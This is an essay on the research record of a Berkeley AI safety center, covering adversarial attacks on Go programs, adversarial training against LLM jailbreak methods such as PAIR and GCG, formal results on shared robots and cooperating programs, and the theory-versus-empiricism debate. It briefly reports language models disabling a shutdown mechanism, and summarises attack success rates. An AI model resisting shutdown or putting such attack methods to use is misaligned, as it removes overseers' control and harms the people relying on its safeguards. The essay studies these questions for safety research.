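Every adversary in this table used some version of the ring. People find the versions similar and about equally easy to avoid, but a program that had learned to handle one could still lose to another. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack against a December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to give away two stones, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but won less often when it examined more.

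The defenses did increase the computation needed for attacks. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, one new adversary won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any single known attack also took little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggested looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. They also proposed programs that keep learning while under attack, an idea Gleave had been working on in 2020.

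After ruling out the type of network, they suspected that self-play was the cause. A program that only plays against an equally strong copy of itself may never encounter a strange strategy that exploits a fault they share. Similarly, self-play agents in *Overcooked* had never learned to use the other pot or to give way, because playing with their copies didn't require it.

### Attackers and defenders in 2025 and 2026

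Researchers now train language models against attackers as well. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method in which one model learns to write prompts that elicit harmful answers while another learns to resist them. This training lowered the success rates of established attack methods that adjust their prompts to the model under attack. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. The defense was less effective against GCG, which doesn't have to produce readable text. GCG's success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% that an earlier defense had achieved.

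These are large improvements, and the attacks were not limited to a fixed list of prompts. But the 11.3% success rate is for the attacker that had trained with the defender. In Go, defended programs also usually beat the adversaries they had trained with, then lost to new ones. Training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) returns to simulated robots, with AI coding agents in place of reinforcement learning. In each of eight generations, five attackers write programs to disrupt a robot, and one defender writes a program to protect it. The robots are a humanoid that has to walk three meters and a car that has to drive 60 meters along a clear road. Some defenses worked, but other attacks kept getting through. By the fifth and sixth generations, the humanoid's attackers had begun to target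 the new defense itself. The experiment was run only once for each robot, so it doesn't show whether defenders would catch up in a longer contest.

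## The rest of the output, and a count of the whole by method

Most of the center's formal papers are about one person and one machine, but one result is about a machine that serves several people and another is about machines that deal with each other. Both were established by proof and are largely the work of Andrew Critch, a mathematician who worked at MIRI and at the center.

### A machine with two owners

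Suppose Alice and Bob buy a robot together. They want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when everyone has the same beliefs, such a policy gives each person's *utility* (a number for how much an outcome is worth to that person) a fixed weight and maximizes the expected value of the weighted sum.

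In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved that fixed weights are not enough when the owners have different beliefs. In their example, the robot is about to divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

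| What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on Alice below 1/3: gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Weight between 1/3 and 2/3: halves the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Weight above 2/3: gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Gives Alice the cake if it is red and Bob if it is green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet, and both owners prefer it to sharing because each is 90% sure of winning. No fixed pair of weights produces it. At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two actions and could choose between them by color, but one of the owners would still expect no more than 20.

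The robot can settle the bet by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot then observed. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each, and Alice gave an observation a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the new weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.75 and 0.25. If the observation was a red cake, Alice gets all of it, because 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 is more than the 20 from sharing. If Alice gave three times the probability Bob did to each of five observations in a row, starting from equal weights, her weight would be 243 times his.

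In general, the robot chooses the action that maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ is Alice's starting weight, and P₁(o) is the probability her beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed, given its actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility she would expect from the action if she had seen the same things. The second term is the same for Bob. The robot therefore judges what is good for each person using that person's own beliefs.

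The proof first shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some pair of weights. This holds because the owners can let the robot pick between two policies at random before it starts, so any average of two achievable results is also achievable. Critch and Russell then treated the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and if it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary world equals the weighted sum, so the robot faces an ordinary POMDP in which the coin is part of the hidden state. It updates its belief about the coin by Bayes' rule and uses that belief as the new weights. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation is evidence about the coin, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's rule.

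Critch (2017) noted in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that if a person's mind worked like this, observing the world would change which goals she pursued, and she might feel she was discovering answers to moral questions.

Critch hoped that two nations would be more willing to share a powerful AI system, and less inclined to race each other to build one, if both expected to benefit from the agreement. He also listed what the theorem leaves out. It doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that ignores Bob completely is also Pareto-optimal. One owner may expect less from the agreement than from walking away. Both may gain by lying about their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but in practice Bob may have seen something that Alice would give up some control to learn.

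Critch and Russell added that the owners must remain willing to honor the agreement after the robot has settled the bets. This seems the hardest condition for nations to meet, because the side that predicted badly ends up with almost no influence and has a strong reason to withdraw.

A reviewer who surveyed AI safety research for donors in 2017 thought the conclusion counted against the assumptions. Someone negotiating over an AI system would surely want it to learn where she was wrong and serve her better, not to decide she was a poor forecaster and ignore her. That is a good reason not to treat the policy as fair or wise, but it doesn't undermine the proof, which describes what two people would accept when each judges the deal by beliefs the other has failed to change.

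Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell presented the result at NeurIPS in 2018 as *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, with a simple simulated agent to illustrate it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Critch's other result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the first player's payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
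|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 2.

The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies each get 2 points, and neither programmer would gain by submitting something else. But if one programmer adds a comment to the code or rewrites it in another language, the programs defect.

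*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studied a less fragile program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One would expect both searches to fail, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

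The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove the statement "if p has a proof, then p is true," it can also prove p itself. Here p is the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. It follows from their code that if p has a proof within the limit, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. The system can prove this implication, so it can prove p.

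That argument has a gap, because the ordinary theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, while FairBot stops looking after k characters. Earlier researchers, including Patrick LaVictoire and Mihály Bárász, had studied idealized players that could search forever, which no computer can do. Critch closed the gap by keeping track of the length at each step:

1. Construct a sentence ψ that amounts to "if this sentence has a short proof, then p." Logicians have long known how to write sentences that refer to themselves.
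2. Suppose ψ has a short proof. The system can then prove that ψ has one. Combining this with ψ gives a proof of p that still fits within FairBot's limit.
3. If p has a proof within the limit, the FairBots find it and p is true. So if ψ has a short proof, p is true.
4. This is what ψ asserts, so the first three steps amount to a proof of ψ.
5. For large k, that proof counts as short. By step 3, p is true.

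Step 5 works because it takes few characters to write a large number. A million is only 20 digits long in binary. The length of the proof for a limit of k characters therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of k, so the proof always fits within the limit once k is large enough. This assumes that proofs don't become too much longer when the system has to describe them, which Critch thought reasonable for software designed to make proofs easy to check.

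He then extended the result to any two programs that each cooperate once they find a proof that the other will. The programs can otherwise differ, as long as each allows for longer proofs when the other's code is longer. No program can exploit FairBot, because if its opponent will defect, there is no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

The result also challenges the common view that a player does better by defecting when this can't affect what the other player does. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. A program that would print "defect" at the last second is not FairBot. The other program, having read its code, would have found no proof of cooperation and defected as well.

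The theorem is a long way from practical use. Critch proved that a large enough k exists but did not calculate it, and trying every possible proof takes time that grows exponentially with k. Each program also needs a way to verify that the code it reads is the code the other is running. Russell suggested a more practical version in which programs carry proofs of some of their own properties, so that others only need to check them. Cooperation between machines can also be bad for people, since two companies' pricing programs could use the same reasoning to keep prices high.

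Critch posted the paper in February 2016, while he was at MIRI and six months before the center opened. The center counts it as its own because he took it through peer review there. It appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*.

### The professors' other research

The founders also continued research programs of their own, and the center listed the results among its publications.

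Dragan's group worked mainly on robots and self-driving cars. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had a car predict how human drivers would respond to it. At an intersection, the car might back up slightly to encourage the other driver to go first. In 2017, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues asked people whether they wanted a car that drove as they did. Most preferred a more cautious car, though they tended to believe its style was their own.

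Some of this work tested the center's ideas about reward learning on physical machines. Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let people push a robot arm to correct it. A push meant to keep a cup closer to the table also changes other things about the arm's path, so the robot revised its estimate of only one feature at a time. Jaime Fisac and colleagues (2018) had a flying robot model a person walking nearby as noisily rational and keep estimating β, her reliability. When she moved in a way the model hadn't predicted, the robot lowered its estimate of β, became less sure where she would go next and stayed farther away.

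Griffiths's group studied how people think, and much of its work treats human errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. For example, people who start from an irrelevant number when making an estimate tend to end up too close to it. Falk Lieder and colleagues explained this as a reasonable decision to stop adjusting when further thought isn't worth the effort. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Joshua Peterson and colleagues, including Griffiths and Russell, trained a neural network on choices generated by psychological theories before training it on real people's choices, which reduced the amount of human data it needed.

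In game theory, Halpern and Rafael Pass studied "translucent" players, who believe that others may notice if they change their plans. This is a weaker form of the openness in Critch's paper and can also make cooperation rational. Wellman's group simulated financial markets in which some traders try to manipulate prices. Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield asked why societies enforce "silly" rules that benefit nobody directly. They answered that enforcing such rules shows newcomers that the group will enforce important ones too, so an AI system that ignored the silly rules might weaken that signal.

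Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) proposes a definition of what it means for one particular event to have caused another. He and Meir Friedenberg later used a causal model to divide blame among several agents. Karthika Mohan and the computer scientist Judea Pearl used causal diagrams to work out what researchers can learn from data with missing entries.

The robotics and cognitive science papers are close to the center's main subject, since a machine that learns from people needs a good model of them. Most of the game theory and causality papers are less closely related to it. Halpern and Wellman had worked on these subjects for many years and would probably have written most of the papers anyway.

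### *Human Compatible* and the mainstream conferences

Russell presented the center's program to a general audience in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019. The book explains the standard model, the dangers of machines with fixed objectives, the three principles and the research questions they raise. It also covers bias, employment, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Russell illustrates the problem of serving more than one person with an imagined household robot that tells its owner to make her own dinner because people elsewhere need its help more urgently.

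Russell had two aims for the book. The first was to make the public aware of the problem without sensationalism. The *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Daily Telegraph* and *Forbes* all put it among their best books, so it probably reached many readers. The second was to place safety at the center of AI research and begin to change how researchers think. As evidence of this, he cited praise from leading scientists, including Pearl, who wrote that the book had made him "a convert." This is weak evidence about a whole field, because the praise came from a few eminent readers and publishers collect such comments to sell books. Russell expected most AI researchers to keep the standard model until somebody showed that the new one could replace it in practice.

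The center's policy of publishing at mainstream conferences had the same aim, since in Russell's view "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored." He named NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI, UAI, ICLR and HRI, which cover machine learning, AI and robotics. Of the 16 papers in the count below, 13 appeared at these six conferences. The other three appeared at a robotics symposium, at a workshop and in a logic journal.

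MIRI took almost the opposite course in 2018, when it announced that it would keep most new results private by default because it thought some might be dangerous to publish. The center's policy had the advantage that outside experts reviewed nearly all of its best-known work before publication.

Russell could also reach researchers early in their careers through his textbook. Its fourth edition, published in 2020, covers most of the technical material in the center's main papers. Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book.

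### An outside reviewer's judgment

The reviewer who objected to negotiable reinforcement learning surveyed the whole field every year and assessed the center in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The first assessment was short because the center wasn't looking for donations. The reviewer found the papers on the off switch and obedience thoughtful but wasn't convinced of their main point, that a machine uncertain about its objective would accept correction as fully as safety requires. The reviewer still considered the research good and the team promising, and listed negotiable reinforcement learning as MIRI's work in that survey.

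In 2018 the reviewer described the center as much more applied, and closer to machine learning, than MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The reviewer called active inverse reward design very clever but asked for more examples, and welcomed the paper that inferred people's mistaken beliefs because it offered a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The center's research on nearer-term issues seemed less important to the reviewer.

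The 2019 survey was the most favorable. It said the center was better than many other safety organizations at engaging with academia, and it rated two papers excellent, the one on learning human biases and the one on attainable utility preservation. The reviewer admitted not fully understanding why either method worked and wondered how the second avoided Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It does so because the theorem is about inferring preferences, and attainable utility preservation doesn't infer any.

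These surveys record how an informed reader reacted at the time, but they are not a careful check of the results. One person wrote them in spare time, covered many organizations and had friends at the center.

The 2019 survey also gives the center's spending, which was $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. The center therefore took about a year longer to reach $2 million a year than Open Philanthropy had forecast in 2016. The forecast as a whole was wrong, even if the part about reputation was right.

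### Sixteen papers by method

Russell's 2020 review of the center lists its main outputs, excluding the work done at Cornell and Michigan. The list contains 16 technical papers, not counting books, a long report on existential risk, and papers that first appeared in 2020. The table below dates each by its first appearance, which was sometimes years before formal publication.

A paper gets a mark for a theorem if it states and proves a general result. Deriving an algorithm is not enough. The last column includes any experiment with real people or physical robots, and any analysis of data from such an experiment.

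| Paper | Year | Theorem | Simulation | Neural network | People or robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | 2016 | Yes | Yes | | |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 2016 | Yes | Yes | | |
| *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* | 2016 | Yes | | | |
| *Should Robots be Obedient?* | 2017 | Yes | Yes | | |
| *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* | 2017 | | Yes | | |
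| *Inverse Reward Design* | 2017 | | Yes | | |
| *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update* | 2018 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| *Where Do You Think You're Going?* | 2018 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Active Inverse Reward Design* | 2018 | | Yes | | |
| *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* | 2018 | Yes | Yes | | |
| *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* | 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* | 2019 | | Yes | | |
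| *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* | 2019 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| *Adversarial Policies* | 2019 | | Yes | Yes | |
| *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* | 2019 | | Yes | Yes | |
| *On the Utility of Learning about Humans* | 2019 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **8** | **15** | **5** | **4** |

Half of the papers prove a theorem, and all but one include a simulation. The exception is Critch's paper on Löb's theorem, which began at MIRI. Seven papers have both a theorem and a simulation, and two of these also use data from people. Four have only a simulation. No paper uses a physical robot.

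The methods changed over time. All three papers from 2016 contain a theorem, compared with two of the six from 2019. Neural networks and human participants first appear in 2018.

Some of the marks are generous. The simulations in *The Off-Switch Game* and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* only illustrate the mathematics. In the bandit and Lunar Lander studies, the networks were only used to calculate good actions. The people in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* had taken part in another team's experiment. Without these marks, the totals would be 13 simulations, three neural networks and three studies with people.

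The center chose the list itself, to show its progress on the new model. The list omits the experiments with robot arms and flying robots, and the work on designing a separate reward function for each environment. That work had 330 participants across five studies, more than any paper in the table.

### The long appendix

The review ends with a much longer list of 183 publications, which includes work from the Cornell and Michigan groups. The list is a poor basis for a count because it runs into 2020 and contains a good deal of work by the professors that has little to do with safety. It also has some stray entries, such as a patent application for software that manipulates pictures of faces and a paper on visual navigation with a journal, *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, listed as its author. A paper on auctions is dated 2012, four years before the center opened. The list also includes both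 *Servant of Many Masters* and its successor, which have the same main result.

Without the 37 entries dated 2020 and the one dated 2012, 145 remain. Titles and places of publication give a rough idea of each one's main method or field:

| Kind of work | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Proofs and formal models, including game theory and causality | 45 |
| Machine learning, planning and simulation | 40 |
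| Robots, cars and their interaction with people | 30 |
| Cognitive science | 25 |
| General books, essays and social criticism | 5 |

Each publication counts once, because a title rarely shows whether a paper contains both a proof and an experiment. Several could fit in a related group instead, so the counts may be off by five or more.

The totals depend heavily on who joined the center. Dragan was an author of most of the robotics papers, and Griffiths of nearly all the cognitive science papers. Halpern was an author of more than half of the formal work, very little of which concerns machines that learn what people want. Without his papers, the formal group would have about 20 papers, slightly fewer than the cognitive science group.

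## Whether the record undercuts a division between theory and empiricism

Writers on AI safety often divide its early research into theory and empirical machine learning, and some add that this early research neglected the empirical side. They draw the division differently, and it may separate organizations, papers, or assumptions (ideally rational agents versus trained networks). The center's record counts against a clean division between organizations and, less strongly, against one between papers, but it mostly fits a division between assumptions.

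### Who divides the field, and how

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, drew a careful version of the contrast in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). The approach he called Engineering starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The approach he called Philosophy starts from the limit of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments that no current system could act out. Both sides worry about misaligned objectives, but engineers point to cases such as Facebook's recommender system, and philosophers to conceptual arguments like those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They disagree about self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Philosophers tend to expect more data to fix this, and they worry more about situations in which people couldn't supply the right data even in principle.

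Steinhardt was describing attitudes rather than writing a history, and he found neither approach satisfying. He thought most machine learning researchers underrate the Philosophy approach, whose adherents give too little weight to data. In the comments on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a later post in his series, he put the field's default at 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy and said he would prefer closer to half and half. Russell had argued both from present-day social media feeds and from an abstract optimizer.

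The complaint about neglect comes from McLean's (2024) *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports his interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* summarizes their answers about the field's mistakes. Nine thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments for why AI is dangerous, mainly those of Bostrom and of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Only four thought its research had relied too much on theory, and they mostly meant past research. Two of the experts named MIRI's use of idealized models such as AIXI, a mathematical agent with unlimited computing power. Gleave, one of the 17, agreed that the field should be more empirical but warned that it could go too far.

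McLean did not choose a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer. Evan Hubinger, who had worked there, said theory was the best anyone could do when MIRI did most of its theoretical work, because no capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. A commenter replied that researchers could have run some experiments earlier, such as attacking Go programs soon after the open-source program Leela Zero came out in 2017.

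The center's record supports the commenter on this point. Gleave and his colleagues made simulated athletes fall over with attacks that required neither a general-purpose model nor much computing power. Hubinger's defense is stronger for questions that arise only with general-purpose models, such as whether a system that understands its overseers will try to deceive them.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) tabulates 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026. "Foundations and strategy" accounts for 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. The paper presents this as a shift from philosophy to empirical work. But the first period contains only nine events, six of them in "foundations and strategy", and every event before 2013 is the founding of an organization. The counts also depend on how thoroughly the compiler searched each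 period. They are much better evidence of which subjects attracted new institutions than of how researchers worked.

### Between organizations

Accounts differ on which side of the division the center was on, which suggests that early safety research did not divide neatly by organization. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* places the center under value learning, which it groups with MIRI's mathematics and with broad reasoning about humanity's future. The outside reviewer of 2018 called the center much more applied than MIRI. *Conceptual issues in AI safety* (2018) divides the field by time horizon and describes only the long-term work as theoretical. It puts the supervision of reward-based learning, the center's main subject, in the middle of that range.

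In a 2020 talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, Shah sorted organizations by the problem they worked on. He grouped the center with OpenAI, DeepMind and the research nonprofit Ought because all four worked on how to specify what a machine should do. He associated MIRI with the problem of understanding an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The center's proofs therefore fall in the same group as the experiments of two large laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind.

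*A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts research by subject, not method, so an experiment in which a robot learns rewards in a simulated grid falls under "foundations." Some of the apparent move from philosophy to experiments may therefore be a change in the subjects studied.

The same people also did both theoretical and empirical work. Russell co-wrote the first paper on assistance games and the study of opponents that win by falling over. Dragan co-wrote that first paper and the Lunar Lander study. Critch moved between MIRI and the center, and took his proof about cooperating programs with him.

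A contrast between MIRI's mathematics and OpenAI's trained networks can be accurate even if CHAI did both kinds of work. But a history with only two kinds of organization leaves out a prominent organization that combined them. One center is too little evidence to establish how common such mixtures were.

The center also ran experiments on trained networks, but its director did not present that study as a test of its central theory. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, describes assistance games, obedience and the cooking experiments as parts of the new model of AI. He discusses the fragility of deep reinforcement learning later, under "Other research outputs," as work that overlaps with the concerns of the wider AI community.

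### Between papers

Nearly half of the center's 16 main papers contain both a theorem and a simulation, so they don't fit neatly into either theory or experiment. But the theorem and simulation in a paper can have little to do with each other. A more informative test is whether the experiment could have shown that the theory was wrong or didn't apply.

In some papers, the experiments or simulations could have contradicted the theory. In Milli and Dragan's study, people who were trying to teach did not behave as the model of teaching predicted. *Should Robots be Obedient?* used simulations to show that its guarantee can fail when the robot's list of features is incomplete. The simulation in *The Off-Switch Game*, however, illustrates the mathematics and could hardly have contradicted it.

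Later experimenters also took questions from formal results. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not determine which of the many possible explanations of a person's behavior a neural network would find in practice. The network could have found a sensible one, but in Shah's study of human biases it didn't. Without further assumptions, he told AXRP, "you basically just get nonsense." The experiment showed that a failure the theorem had only proved possible occurred in practice. It also connected work at two organizations, since the theorem came from Oxford.

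The center's own work also connects theory to experiment. The 2016 paper on assistance games acknowledged that a person and a robot can't agree on their policies in advance. The 2018 pilot study examined whether people teach a robot even without such an agreement, and in 2019 Carroll and colleagues measured how badly agents trained with copies of themselves cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

On the other side, the experiments typically used a program to play the human, and it followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret her. Such an experiment can show that an algorithm works, how much data it needs and what happens when one chosen assumption fails, but not that the formula describes people. In Milli and Dragan's study, the robot designed for teachers had an advantage with simulated teachers but lost it with real ones. Only four of the 16 papers use any data from people.

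Steinhardt's Engineering approach draws on the behavior of existing machine learning systems, so running an experiment is not enough to count as Engineering. Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot meets terrain its designer forgot, was built around a thought experiment. Among the center's main papers before 2019, only the Lunar Lander study used a neural network, as a tool for choosing actions. By this definition, the center did little Engineering in its first years, though it ran simulations from the start.

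None of the 16 papers tested the off-switch result, the center's best-known theorem, on a trained network or with real people. The later experiments in which language models disabled a shutdown mechanism don't test it either, because those models weren't built to be uncertain about what people want.

Some of the simulations in papers that combine methods may reflect what reviewers liked more than a considered view about how to study safety. A proof with a small simulation is a familiar format at the conferences where the center published. A commenter on McLean's interviews observed that researchers often include both theory and experiments for the sake of publication, and thought that this improves the science. The shared format is still useful because it exposed formal work to people who would ask whether it worked when implemented.

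### Between assumptions

A paper can report an experiment and still assume an ideal agent. Most of the center's early work assumes that the robot updates its beliefs correctly and maximizes expected reward, and that the person pursues a fixed reward function, perhaps with mistakes.

The researchers repeatedly examined the assumption about people. They studied people who misunderstand how a game works, people still learning what they like, and programs that plan badly in five ways. But in each of these studies, the person had a fixed reward function, and her mistakes were in how she pursued it or in what she knew. None of the studies included someone with no settled preference between two options. The cooking study's model of people had no reward function, but only because the game supplied the score.

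The assumption about machines got much less attention. The exception was the experiment in which a simulated runner did better when it couldn't see its adversary. That result is the best evidence in the center's early record that theorems about ideal agents may not describe trained ones.

Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's experts, made a broader version of the objection. Early writers pictured an agent that reasons from first principles, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes a reward. Leading systems instead get most of their ability from huge amounts of training data. Bernardi suggested that if one of these systems seeks power, it may do so because it learned to from people, rather than because power helps with almost any goal.

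Shah had questioned the same picture while at the center. *Value Learning*, a series of essays he began in 2018, concludes that giving an AI the correct utility function would be very difficult, then asks why an AI should have one at all. The usual answer relied on *coherence arguments*. Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. It will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink it started with, so anyone could repeat the trades until its money ran out. According to these arguments, an advanced machine would avoid such losses and would therefore act as if it maximized some utility function. Many people concluded that it would pursue a goal single-mindedly.

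AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out Shah's objection. Whatever an agent has done, some utility function assigns a higher value to that exact history than to any other. A robot that opens and shuts a cupboard all day perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to that day and 0 to any other. Coherence therefore rules out no behavior, including behavior that is plainly not directed at a goal, so it can't by itself establish that a machine will have a goal. The robot's function is like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's useless explanations, which rewards a person for whatever she does.

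Two replies accepted part of Shah's argument. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called it technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the pressure to be coherent still pushes machines toward pursuing goals. Shah and Grace can both be right, because this pressure can exist without logically guaranteeing that machines will pursue goals. The strength of the pressure depends on how people build and train the machines, which is partly an empirical question.

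The center's theorems don't depend on whether advanced systems naturally behave like ideal maximizers, because they concern a machine deliberately designed to maximize a person's reward while remaining unsure what that reward is. But if advanced systems don't naturally behave this way, someone has to show that a particular trained system is close enough to an ideal maximizer before applying the theorems to it. The center had begun that work by 2019 but had not gone far, so the division between ideal agents and trained networks also existed within the center.

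### Critics within the center

Shah also objected to assistance games on practical grounds. In his 2020 talk, he said they required an extremely large amount of computation and a good model of how people's behavior relates to their preferences. He accepted that a theorem rules out a fully general solution, but called the real-world problem "merely very, very difficult."

The objection about the amount of computation required has weakened. The 2018 planning method removed a large part of that computation, and in 2025 the Minecraft assistant handled too many possible goals to list. The objection about human models remains, because that assistant depended on recordings of people doing one kind of task.

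He raised another problem for value learning in general. A machine that learns from people's demonstrations or judgments may never do better than those people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could surprise experts with its 37th move against Lee Sedol because the rules of Go define exactly what counts as winning. Assistance games partly avoid this limit, since a robot that has inferred a person's goal can plan for it better than she can. But the robot first has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes, which is again the problem of modeling her.

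Critch's criticism was more sweeping. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten areas by how much new work in them would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something as bad. He listed papers from the center as good examples in several areas:

| Area | Helpfulness | Examples from the center |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*; *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* |
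| Agent foundations | 3/10 | *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* |
| Human–robot interaction | 6/10 | *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; *Should Robots be Obedient?*; *Where Do You Think You're Going?*; *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* |

He gave agent foundations, the area that includes his own proof, a low score for helpfulness. But he rated it 8/10 for what it teaches researchers, the highest score in the table on that measure, because it questions assumptions that others take for granted. He gave his highest helpfulness scores, 8/10, to work on making machine learning interpretable and accountable.

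Critch thought companies would develop preference learning anyway, to sell products and advertisements. He also thought progress in aligning one machine with one user would bring powerful systems to market sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. He liked human–robot interaction because it makes researchers think about real people and their vulnerabilities.

Paul Christiano, who had led early work on training agents from human comparisons, disagreed. He replied that if developers can better control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants. He also questioned Critch's related claim that making systems more reliable in unfamiliar conditions mainly brings their release forward. A company might release a product once its speed and reliability together are good enough, he argued, and better methods would then make the released product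 more reliable. Critch answered that release decisions depend mostly on reliability, so progress on it mostly changes the release date.

Shah defended part of preference learning on Critch's own terms. If a government demanded that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human, somebody would have to turn that demand into a training signal, and methods for learning from comparisons and corrections do this. Shah was less excited about his own paper on human biases, which was also on Critch's list, because it had less to do with this problem. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued that alignment is necessary for safety even if it isn't sufficient.

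In his replies, Critch maintained that giving everyone a machine that serves only its user could make society less stable. He wanted systems that fit into society and behave in ways that others can see are fair. He and David Krueger had argued at greater length for looking beyond single machines in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), which covers 29 research directions, according to CHAI's announcement. The center accepted some of this. In his 2022 report, Russell calls the interactions among independent AI systems an understudied risk and promises to make them a significant part of the center's research.

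These arguments depend mostly on how companies and governments will behave, which none of the center's early proofs or experiments addressed. They also show that the division between theory and experiment mattered little to Critch, one of the center's most mathematical researchers. He gave the same score to the proofs about assistance games and the tests with Lunar Lander players. He organized research areas by how many people and machines they involve, and by that measure nearly all the center's early work, formal or experimental, had the same limitation.

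### What later practice took from the center

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely used alignment method close to the center's subject. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, and to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues. Neither came from the center. By a keyword count in the same history, papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as the technique became a standard part of building language models.

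RLHF and the center's reward-learning papers use nearly the same formula for how people choose, but this isn't evidence that one came from the other, because Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the version for two options in 1952. The center's 2020 paper showing that comparisons, demonstrations and other evidence fit one formula came three years after the experiments by Christiano and his colleagues, and it explained existing methods more than it inspired them.

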